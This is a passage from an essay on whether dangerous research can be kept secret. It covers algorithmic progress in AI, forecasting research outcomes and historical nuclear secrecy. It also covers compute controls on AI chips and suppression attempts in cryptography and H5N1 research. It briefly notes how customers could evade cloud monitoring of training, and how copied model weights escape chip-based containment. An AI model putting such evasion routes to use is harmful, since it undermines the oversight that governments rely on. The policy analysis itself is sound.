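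Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and recurrent networks of several sizes and compared how fast each improved with more compute. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the recurrent network to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend gave a gain of about 77-fold at the compute budgets of 2017 and, even for an early version of the transformer, 352-fold at those of 2023. They estimated the combined gain from all the inventions at about 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, they compared the logarithms, and on that scale the switch to transformers accounted for 72 per cent of the total.

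These large figures are extrapolations. The biggest network in the experiments had 29 million weights, far fewer than the leading models of 2023, so a small error in the slope would produce a large error in the figures. Researchers have also spent much more time learning to tune transformers than large recurrent networks, so the true gap may be smaller. Even so, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the general finding, that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large scales, as established.

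Gundlach and colleagues conclude that important inventions are hard to identify early, because they may look modest until someone pays for a large test. Some might even do worse than existing methods at small scale. The transformer is only a partial example, since its 77-fold gain was large and the 2017 paper already showed a clear advantage. But nobody could tell from the 2017 results that the advantage would keep growing.

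A better example is the rule for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more training data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase on model size. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed in the Chinchilla paper that model and data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules perform almost alike in the range the OpenAI group had tested, but that the difference grows beyond it, and by 2023 the newer rule reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. The OpenAI researchers were specialists with every incentive to find the better rule, but they missed it because the two rules differed little at the scales they could observe.

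### Can experts pick the winner?

Several groups have tested how well people or AI models can predict research results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, removed the results, and asked 25 specialists in language processing which idea had performed better. Most of the specialists had published on the topic. Each of 45 pairs went to five of them, and the majority verdict was right 48.9 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

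The specialists agreed with the majority in about three-quarters of their votes, so they evidently shared a sense of what a good idea looks like, but it didn't help them pick the winners. Their task was hard, because the pairs came from a deliberately difficult subset and the specialists spent only about nine minutes on each. With 45 pairs, the margin of error is around 15 percentage points either way, so they may be somewhat better than chance. But even a sample this small would have been enough to detect a reviewer who could reliably spot winners.

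An AI model that Wen and colleagues trained on 6,000 earlier pairs got 64.4 per cent of the same 45 right, and 77 per cent of a larger set of 1,585. So past papers contain usable clues. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) starts from the premise that such outcomes are very hard to predict, but that researchers routinely form useful intuitions from earlier work.

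Newer models can predict the results of experiments better than chance without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) tested five leading models on 288 changes to small machine-learning programs. AI models proposed the changes, and the researchers ran each one to measure its effect. The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the effect right for 82 per cent of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results.

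All five models underestimated the biggest effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, the best model typically predicted 1.2 and the worst 0.5. Some underestimation is unavoidable, because an unsure forecaster does best by staying close to the average. But it makes exceptional results harder to screen for, since even a good forecaster will rate many of them as merely promising.

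All of these tests are also much easier than the question facing a cautious author, who has to judge what other people might build on an idea in a decade. The forecasters only had to say whether an idea would work on a known task within the next few days or months.

### Papers recognised late

Some results go unnoticed for decades. Bibliometricians, who study citation patterns, call the papers that report them sleeping beauties. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) looked for them among 22 million papers from all the sciences, spanning more than a century.

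Earlier studies had used arbitrary cut-offs, such as a minimum number of years asleep. Ke and colleagues instead drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year, and added up how far the paper fell short of the line in between:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication to the best year. A paper whose yearly citations rise by one each year until they reach ten has a B of 0. A paper that gets no citations for its first ten years and then ten in the next has a B of 45.

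The great majority of papers had low scores, but the scores ran continuously into the thousands, with no gap separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. Many of the extreme cases became influential more than 50 years after publication, often in another discipline. A 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson went largely unnoticed for over a century. One of the top sleeping beauties in physics was by Albert Einstein and two colleagues, so even a famous author did not guarantee early recognition. Ke and colleagues add that existing mathematical models of citation cannot predict late recognition, since they all assume that papers that will matter attract attention early.

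Citations are an imperfect measure of danger. Weapons programmes don't disclose which papers they use, and most papers that attract citations only long after publication are harmless. But Van Raan found that more than half of these "sleeping beauties" in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science were application-oriented. A review at the time of publication would have had little chance of recognising the importance of papers like Pearson's, because the field that eventually used them did not yet exist.

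### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who screens research before publication can release a result that later proves critical, or withhold one that would have done no harm. The first mistake eventually becomes obvious, but the second usually goes unnoticed because nobody sees the work that others would have built on the withheld paper. The botulinum scare was an exception, because other laboratories exposed the mistake.

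One of the two mistakes is also far more common than the other. Suppose a field produces 10,000 papers a year, 10 of which will prove critical, and that excellent reviewers stop 80 per cent of the critical papers and only 5 per cent of the harmless ones. These figures are invented, and they are generous to the reviewers given how the specialists did in the test by Wen and colleagues.

| | Critical | Harmless | Total |
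|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 8 | about 500 | about 508 |
| Published | 2 | about 9,490 | about 9,492 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The reviewers withhold 508 papers, of which 8 are critical. That is about 62 harmless papers for every critical one, and two critical papers still get out. There are so many harmless papers that even a small error rate produces hundreds of false alarms. For half of the withheld papers to be critical, the reviewers would have to cut their false alarms from 5 in 100 harmless papers to fewer than 1 in 1,000.

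Reviewers could easily do worse than this. If they picked 500 papers at random, they would stop, on average, one critical paper every two years. The sharp division into critical and harmless papers is also a simplification, as Ke and colleagues' continuous range of scores suggests. With a stricter definition of "critical", fewer papers would be critical and a higher proportion of the alarms would be false.

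Screening may still be justified. If one of the 8 papers would have led to a catastrophe, delaying 500 others for a year might be worthwhile, depending on how much harm the delay does. But a policy of withholding whatever looks important will mostly withhold harmless work, and its supporters have to be willing to defend that.

### When the danger is visible from the start

In an interview that Time published in January 2023, Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, urged his competitors to be more careful. He said that not everybody was thinking about the dangers, and compared those who weren't to experimentalists, "many of whom don't realize they're holding dangerous material". The interviewer dates the conversation to November 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*).

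The remark could mean that nobody can recognise the material, or that people could if they looked. The second reading is clearly right for some results. Turner, Peierls and the botulinum team all had some idea that their own work was dangerous, because the dangerous use was already known and they only had to notice that their result was a step towards it.

Early flagging of this kind raises the share of withheld papers that are critical. Suppose the same reviewers look only at 1,000 papers in a field with a known danger, where 1 in 20 is critical. They now stop 40 of the 50 critical papers and about 48 of the 950 harmless ones, so nearly half of the papers they withhold are critical. The share rises because critical papers are less rare in this field, even though the reviewers' judgement is no better than before. Biologists can limit review in this way to work on particular pathogens.

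In AI the boundary is harder to draw, because a method that makes training cheaper does so for every purpose. One answer is to treat greater capability itself as the hazard. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues report in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that the AI developer Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress. A company with this policy doesn't have to guess which result will prove critical, because it withholds the whole category, including the many small improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to be worth less than a factor of two.

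Critical results also become easier to predict as a technology develops. Wasil and colleagues think that the Chinchilla paper may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models. That effect was foreseeable in 2022, when the whole field knew what language models could do and was competing to build larger ones. But by then it was too late to keep the transformer secret, because it had been public for five years.

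## Is public knowledge enough to build the technology?

By 1964, much of the physics that Szilard had wanted to keep out of print was in textbooks. France had tested a bomb in 1960, the fourth country to do so, and American officials expected others to follow. Analysts called this the Nth country problem because nobody knew how many there would be. That spring, the Livermore laboratory in California, which designed nuclear weapons for the American government, set out to learn how far a newcomer could get with public information alone.

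### The Nth Country Experiment

The laboratory asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left a year later. The surviving reports are still heavily censored, but the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington group that publishes declassified records, has reconstructed how the experiment worked.

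The goal was a weapon that, even in small numbers, would give a small country "a significant effect on their foreign relations". The physicists could use the laboratory's computers but could read only unclassified material. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions.

The work took three years, though the laboratory had expected it to take one. The physicists chose the harder of the two kinds of bomb used in 1945, partly because they found the problem more appealing. Two critics of the experiment said a government in a hurry might have preferred the easier one. After the team's last briefing at Livermore, according to Dobson, an experienced weapons designer named James Frank told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about as big as the Hiroshima explosion.

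Nobody built the bomb, so the verdict applies to a design on paper and rests on the judgement of experts who knew what a working bomb looked like. The experiment also assumed that the imaginary country already had laboratories, explosives plants and workshops, and that it could make plutonium. According to an appendix, plutonium production was the major expense. A typical estimate for the facility was $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people.

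According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, Livermore picked the physicists for their ignorance of weapons, but they were very good at physics. Asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested not, and placed these three in the top quarter of American PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime designers had not known.

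### Skills that nobody writes down

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that making nuclear weapons depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that the world could, in an "important (though qualified) sense", uninvent them. If all design and production stopped for about two generations, the last people with practical experience would die. The textbooks and blueprints would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to repeat much of the original trial and error.

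MacKenzie and Spinardi draw part of their evidence from the wartime bomb project. Physicists had expected the design to be easy once they had enough plutonium or enriched uranium. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs, because its task would be too simple. The planners had imagined a laboratory the size of a large university's physics department, but Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

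MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories. American designers by then simulated explosions with programs up to a million lines long, but they insisted that someone still had to judge when to trust the results. Only a few dozen people in the country had the full experience. In *The Less Apparent Component*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Dennis puts the number at 50 even at the height of the Cold War, and estimates that turning an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer takes about ten years.

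The remaining evidence comes from other countries' experience. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the United States, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Iraq's programme before the 1991 Gulf War ran for about a decade, employed up to 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers, and bought equipment from willing Western companies, but it never made enough material for one bomb.

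These histories show that a blueprint is not enough, but they are weaker evidence about bomb design. The Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry in a country ruined by war, and however skilled its designers were, it could not test a plutonium bomb until it had plutonium. Iraq was also short of fissile material. Running enrichment equipment takes tacit knowledge too, so the argument holds for a weapons programme as a whole, but we can't tell from the delays how much of that knowledge the designers needed.

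Livermore's own early history comes closer to isolating the role of design. When the laboratory opened in 1952, it had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but Dennis recounts that its first two test bombs failed, and one of them didn't knock down the tower it stood on. Missing documents cannot explain these failures. But the designers had deliberately tried new materials and techniques, so the failures are better evidence of how hard it is to depart from a known design than of how hard it is to copy one.

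The Nth Country Experiment can be reconciled with MacKenzie and Spinardi's account, because Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden designed a simple, bulky weapon and assumed the factories were available, while MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing about whole programmes and often about advanced warheads. The two groups also agree on roughly where reading stops being enough. MacKenzie wrote in *Wasting Assets* (London Review of Books, 1997) that designers can be reasonably confident in a simple atomic bomb without exploding one, but need tests more as weapons become more sophisticated. The three Livermore physicists considered their own bomb credible without a test but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

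### Slower, but not impossible

In the version of their study reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that later programmes benefit from knowing roughly how hard the task is, and that useful skills can come from civilian nuclear power and ordinary military technology. They also could not rule out a simpler route to a crude bomb, and thought South Africa's programme had to some extent taken such short cuts.

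Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper". A programme without experienced people fails more often in its early stages, costs more and takes longer, which gives other governments time to react. But it can hire people who have the experience, as Iran appears to have done by bringing in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor. Pakistan reportedly received a bomb blueprint and enough enriched uranium for two bombs from China in 1982, and Dennis thinks this did little to speed up its programme. If the reports are right, this is some of the best evidence that tacit knowledge matters, because Pakistan then had both the design and the material.

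Dennis also points out that a task can need less tacit knowledge as its tools improve. Biologists copy DNA by the polymerase chain reaction. At first each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. MacKenzie acknowledged that much the same has happened in weapons work since 1945. The Iraqi programme suggests the process is incomplete, because Iraq bought advanced machines and then took years to learn to operate them.

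Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, focuses on organisations rather than knowledge. A country stays a nuclear power only while it pays for the laboratories, trains recruits, refurbishes the weapons and has politicians who still want them. If these things lapse, the system breaks down and becomes increasingly hard to rebuild. Ritchie accepts that a state determined to rearm whatever the consequences could probably do so, and therefore treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. A country that dismantled its warheads but kept the parts could rearm quickly, whereas one that also gave up its reactors would need far longer.

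This account is partly speculative, since no established nuclear power has disarmed, although South Africa comes close. But it gives uninvention a more realistic meaning. The world could regain a good deal of control over nuclear weapons this way, even though the physics papers would remain public.

### Why so few countries have the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In the mid-1990s MacKenzie counted only nine countries that had ever been able to make the bomb, including South Africa, which had given it up. The basic physics was public throughout. The need for tacit knowledge explains only part of the shortfall, since it delays determined states without stopping them. The National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that sustains the explosion, the most significant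 barrier.

Public knowledge is not enough to build a nuclear weapon, because the builder also needs fissile material. Making it takes reactors or enrichment plants, which are expensive and hard to hide. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe many of the controls on this material as a kind of accounting. Governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency record who makes nuclear material, where it goes and what happens to it, and inspectors check the records on site. The material's radioactivity helps them detect and identify it. Enrichment plants get particular attention because their capacity determines a country's breakout time, the shortest time in which it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

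The controls are imperfect. North Korea built up its arsenal partly through illegal supply networks. Even American records could not account for 2.8 tons of plutonium, according to MacKenzie, who added that nobody seriously thought it had been stolen. MacKenzie sensibly concluded that these controls are better at stopping new nuclear states than at proving that an old one has hidden nothing. Many countries that could have built a bomb chose not to, so inspectors can't take all the credit for limiting its spread. But the controls could work only because someone who had read every paper still needed something physical to build a bomb.

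### Unwritten knowledge in AI

AI has similar barriers. Papers and code correspond roughly to the published physics, the experience of people who have trained large models to the weapons designers' judgement, and compute to fissile material.

The experience matters because many methods behave differently in large models. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A developer who has never trained a large model has to find out which ones fail at scale. Choosing and cleaning data is another valuable skill that papers describe poorly. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, suggests that better data may account for most of the progress usually attributed to better algorithms.

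The number of people who can advance the leading models is still fairly small. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) suggests that a secret programme would therefore struggle to recruit top researchers without anyone noticing. Barnett adds that this obstacle would largely disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves.

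AI know-how is probably a weaker barrier than nuclear know-how, because developers can put much of it into a program that works the same way for whoever copies it. A laboratory that publishes its training code gives others hundreds of settings that they would have had to find by experiment. Beginners can also practise cheaply on small models, whereas bomb designers got their most useful experience from nuclear tests, which are expensive and easy to detect. It is hard to tell how much the remaining know-how matters, because newcomers rarely have as much compute as the established companies, and either shortage could cause them to fail.

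### Counting chips

Interest in the comparison with nuclear weapons has also centred on compute. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends treating advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Sastry and colleagues explain why governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need buildings full of equipment and a lot of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, and regulators can count chips and estimate how many calculations they perform.

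The supply of chips is also unusually concentrated. A handful of factories make nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a single company supplies the whole world at some steps of production. By contrast, each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' control lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. On this evidence, chips look easier to control than nuclear equipment.

A reader with every published paper but no money could not train a model to compete with the leading ones, because the chips are scarce and expensive. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 of them. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* noted that chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand still exceeded supply. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, against $433 million for the whole of 2023.

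Keeping track of chips after a sale is harder. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the rules provide no way to check where a chip ends up or what its owner does with it. Cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, can recognise AI training from its pattern of power and network use. A program did this with 95 per cent accuracy in one set of tests. But nobody has systematically tested such programs against customers who disguise their work. Customers can also split a job among several other companies if one turns them away.

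Meters inside the chips would be more reliable, but no existing version could withstand tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Controls also encourage workarounds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which supports a treaty on chips, predicts smuggling, domestic chip industries and research into methods that need less compute.

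### How fast the requirement falls

Even perfect control over chips would become less effective as algorithms improved, because reaching a given capability would take fewer chips. The rate of improvement is very uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed to train a model of fixed capability falls by a factor of about 10 every year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This includes gains from better data and from the later stages of training. A well-known 2024 estimate of about 3 covered only the first and longest stage. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, gets its headline figure by giving some capability levels more weight than others. The median across levels in the same study is 16.

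Better chips lower the cost further. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the compute that a dollar buys has grown by about 1.5 times a year for six decades. If algorithms cut the compute requirement by a factor of a each year and hardware cuts the price of compute by a factor of h, the time for a fixed capability to become ten times cheaper is

years = 1 / log₁₀(a × h)

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train today. On Epoch AI's best guess, a is 10 and h is 1.5, so the cost falls by a factor of 15 a year. The base-10 logarithm of 15 is about 1.18, so a tenfold fall takes 1/1.18, or about 0.85, years. An equally capable model would therefore cost $10 million after about ten months. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, with and without the improvement in hardware.

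| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until ten times less compute | Years until ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 3-fold (the 2024 estimate) | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 50-fold (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The last column assumes that chip buyers get the full benefit of better hardware, which they may not while demand exceeds supply. The first column of results matters more for a government that counts chips. A capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take 100 after three tenfold falls, in about three years on the best guess or ten at the low end of the range. Any legal limit on training compute would have to fall at the same pace to keep covering models with the same capabilities.

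There are good reasons to doubt the higher rates. Companies seldom disclose how much compute they use, so the estimates rely on few data points, and developers can tune a model to do well on the tests that measure capability. Epoch AI itself observes that a tenfold yearly gain would imply a millionfold improvement between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, though their designs do not look that different. It also calculates a gain of only 2.23 times a year from the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. That figure is probably too low, because the experiments left out later-stage training and did not measure the effect of data directly.

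Measurements of the cost of using a model, rather than training one, tend to support the lower figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

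The rate may also slow as a capability moves to smaller computers. The inventions that Gundlach and colleagues found most valuable save far more in large training runs than in small ones, so each reduction in size loses some of the benefit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which new algorithms help only developers who have enough compute to use them. In that case, someone with a fixed number of chips eventually stops improving, however many papers they read. But the paper also suggests that a lasting shortage of compute could lead researchers to develop methods suited to small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

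Distillation, by contrast, helps small developers in particular. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities while using 3 per cent of the compute needed to train that model. A capability can therefore take much less compute to reproduce once somebody else has trained a model that has it.

Sastry and colleagues conclude that controls on compute may determine when people get a capability, and who gets it first, rather than whether they ever get it. The delay is useful if governments use it to prepare defences. Based on the figures in the table, it might last from a few months to a decade.

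### Where the comparison with fissile material fails

Physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, and no new paper can change that. If there is a comparable minimum for the compute needed to reach a given AI capability, nobody knows what it is, and developers keep finding ways to use less. Nuclear inspectors can therefore guard the same few materials for decades, while chip inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. Chips are also harder to find, because border guards cannot detect them with the radiation detectors they use for uranium.

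Sastry and colleagues also note that a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself, because it does the processing and can then process something else. A data centre that trains a dangerous model this month may have spent last month predicting the weather, and an outsider who measures only its power use can't tell the two apart. Chips can also be rented by the hour, unlike enrichment plants.

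AI differs most from nuclear technology in how easily its product can be copied. Enriched uranium is as hard to copy as it was before enrichment, but training a model produces a file that anyone who has it can copy. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of such a file. Readers of a published bomb design still need fissile material, whereas users of published weights can do without most of the chips needed for training. They also need much less of the trainers' tacit knowledge, because the file already contains the results of that skill, much as a laboratory can now buy a machine instead of relying on a technician's exceptional manual skill.

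Running a model still takes compute, so a government that controls chips keeps some influence over how many copies run. Somebody with a few chips can run a few copies but not a million. This limit would matter for a project that needs a huge number of AI agents at once, and much less for one that needs a single capable adviser. Barnett estimates that a model whose training took 100,000 chips can run on a cluster of a few, and that containing it would mean monitoring even clusters that small.

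A country with a proven bomb design has to produce more fissile material for every bomb it builds, whereas an AI developer only has to train a model once and can then copy it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

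## Has published knowledge ever been made secret again?

Controls on uranium and chips don't remove published papers from circulation. Governments have sometimes tried to restrict the knowledge itself, using court orders, patent law, export rules and requests to journals to suppress information that was already public or about to be. Most of these attempts delayed publication by a few months at most. An attempt to restrict information about a machine for enriching uranium had some success for about 15 years.

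### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing American monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had taken five undergraduate science courses and never had access to classified documents. Over six months he toured weapons plants, interviewed government employees with official permission, and worked out how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editors thought that secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security and kept them out of the debate on nuclear weapons. In February 1979 they sent the draft to the Department of Energy to check the technical details.

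The department replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines this as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, or the use of that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, explained that, unusually, the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it. On this reading, Morland's conclusions became secret as soon as he reached them. Officials offered to help rewrite the technical passages, but the editors refused, and in March the government sued.

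In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted an injunction that was, to his knowledge, the first of its kind in American history. He conceded that some of the material was already public. The hydrogen bomb depended on three key concepts, and Warren thought the open literature might contain two of them but not the third. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a bomb also takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys" and so save it time, though nobody estimated how much.

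Warren also relied on the asymmetry between permanent and temporary mistakes. Someone could later correct a wrongful ban, but not a nuclear war.

There is some evidence that Morland had added something to the public record. George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had for years challenged his graduate students to produce a workable hydrogen bomb design, and none had succeeded. When Rathjens saw Morland's draft, he urged the editors not to publish it and then sent it to the government.

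The magazine soon asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already out. Officials had declassified two weapons reports by mistake, and both had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. The library had removed them as soon as someone noticed the error. The two sides agreed that one of the reports revealed all three concepts. In June the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin ruled that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain. Warren could not tell from the evidence on who had access to the shelves whether foreign scientists or spies had seen them.

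He also dismissed several newspaper and magazine articles that had speculated about the design, quoting an earlier ruling that readers discount reports from uncertain sources but believe an official who is in a position to know. This is a good reason to treat a rumour and a disclosure differently. But it also counts against the lawsuit, because the government had now said under oath that Morland's article was accurate. A group of scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained in a letter to a senator that the government had confirmed something nobody could have deduced from unclassified information. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but a student newspaper in Berkeley printed it.

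Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote to another senator. His letter described what he had worked out from public sources, including his own bomb design, though he had not seen Morland's. The department classified this letter too and obtained an order against the Berkeley newspaper, but a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published it on 16 September 1979, and the government gave up its case. Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc* records that Morland's article appeared that November, six months later than the editors had planned. A month later Morland printed corrections that the lawsuit had made possible, based partly on Hansen's letter and on one of the two reports that the Los Alamos library had taken off its shelves.

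### Codes and patents

Cryptography is the science of making and breaking codes. Until the 1970s, most American work on it took place at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Then university researchers began to invent strong encryption methods, and the agency had no equivalent of the Restricted Data rule to use against them.

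*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts how the conflict over cryptography research began. In 1977 the organisers of an engineering symposium received a letter warning that some of the planned talks might break the law on arms exports, which treated military cryptography as a munition. The letter gave only the writer's home address, but he turned out to work for the NSA. The agency's director denied any attempt at suppression, and a Senate committee found that the employee had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, and the government took no action. Professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing.

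The US government imposed secrecy on two patent applications under a 1951 law that allows the Patent Office to order an inventor to keep an invention secret. George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device in 1978. He risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he explained the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The order gave no reasons, no end date and no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received another order for a cheap voice scrambler. Newspapers reported both cases, and the government withdrew the orders within months.

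Research funding gave the agency another possible way to restrict publication. In 1980 it objected to two proposals that Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, co-inventors of the RSA cipher, had submitted to the National Science Foundation, and offered to discuss funding them itself. The foundation kept both researchers as its own grantees, but required Adleman to submit any result that might need classifying and to wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to the wording. The university was already sending its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists for comment.

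The agency also wanted to see papers before publication. A committee of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel rejected a compulsory system and proposed a voluntary one. Authors would send a manuscript to the agency when they submitted it to a journal, and could ignore its advice. Davida, who was on the committee, voted against the proposal because he feared it would lead to a compulsory system.

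By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through this review. The NSA raised concerns about two, and Wallerstein writes that everyone involved was satisfied with the outcome. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found the system still running, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting harm to research. A law review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, declared it a failure. Both can be right, because a system that changes almost nothing does little harm to research but also provides little protection. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

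Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the arrangement. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The agency reviewing the papers also understood them thoroughly. Breit's committee on uranium had much the same advantages in 1940.

Export rules lasted longer. In the mid-1990s the American government still treated most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, so companies needed a licence to sell them abroad. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number an eavesdropper may have to try. The Data Encryption Standard, which American banks relied on, used 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible values.

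The government itself had published that standard in 1977. Foreigners could read how it worked, but American companies could not freely sell them a program that used it. The rules were meant to control sales rather than keep the standard secret, and they worked for a while because companies that sell products generally obey licensing rules. But officials also applied the rules to technical data, and even to talks at open meetings inside the United States, where foreigners might be listening.

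Such rules are much harder to enforce against someone who gives a program away. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Programmers abroad could also write their own from published methods. The US government relaxed most of its export rules in 2000. By then American businesses needed strong encryption to protect themselves. Wallerstein had foreseen this need in 1982, when he warned that too much secrecy could leave the economy open to fraud and sabotage.

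### Bird flu in two journals

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced at a meeting in Malta that his group had made a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had a similar result. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

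The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts, to review both papers. In December, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members called this unprecedented in the life sciences. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal authority over either journal, so the recommendation was only a request. Fouchier had already announced the main conclusion, and the government's press release repeated it.

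Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that both journals agreed in principle, provided that the government found a way to give the full details to researchers who needed them. Nobody found one. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people, including the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. In their report, reprinted by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council in *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they asked who would decide which laboratories qualified, how the details would reach them safely, and who would stop the details from spreading further. Some participants added that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could easily work out the missing details. The group concluded that redaction was not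 viable for these two papers, given how urgently health officials needed the results.

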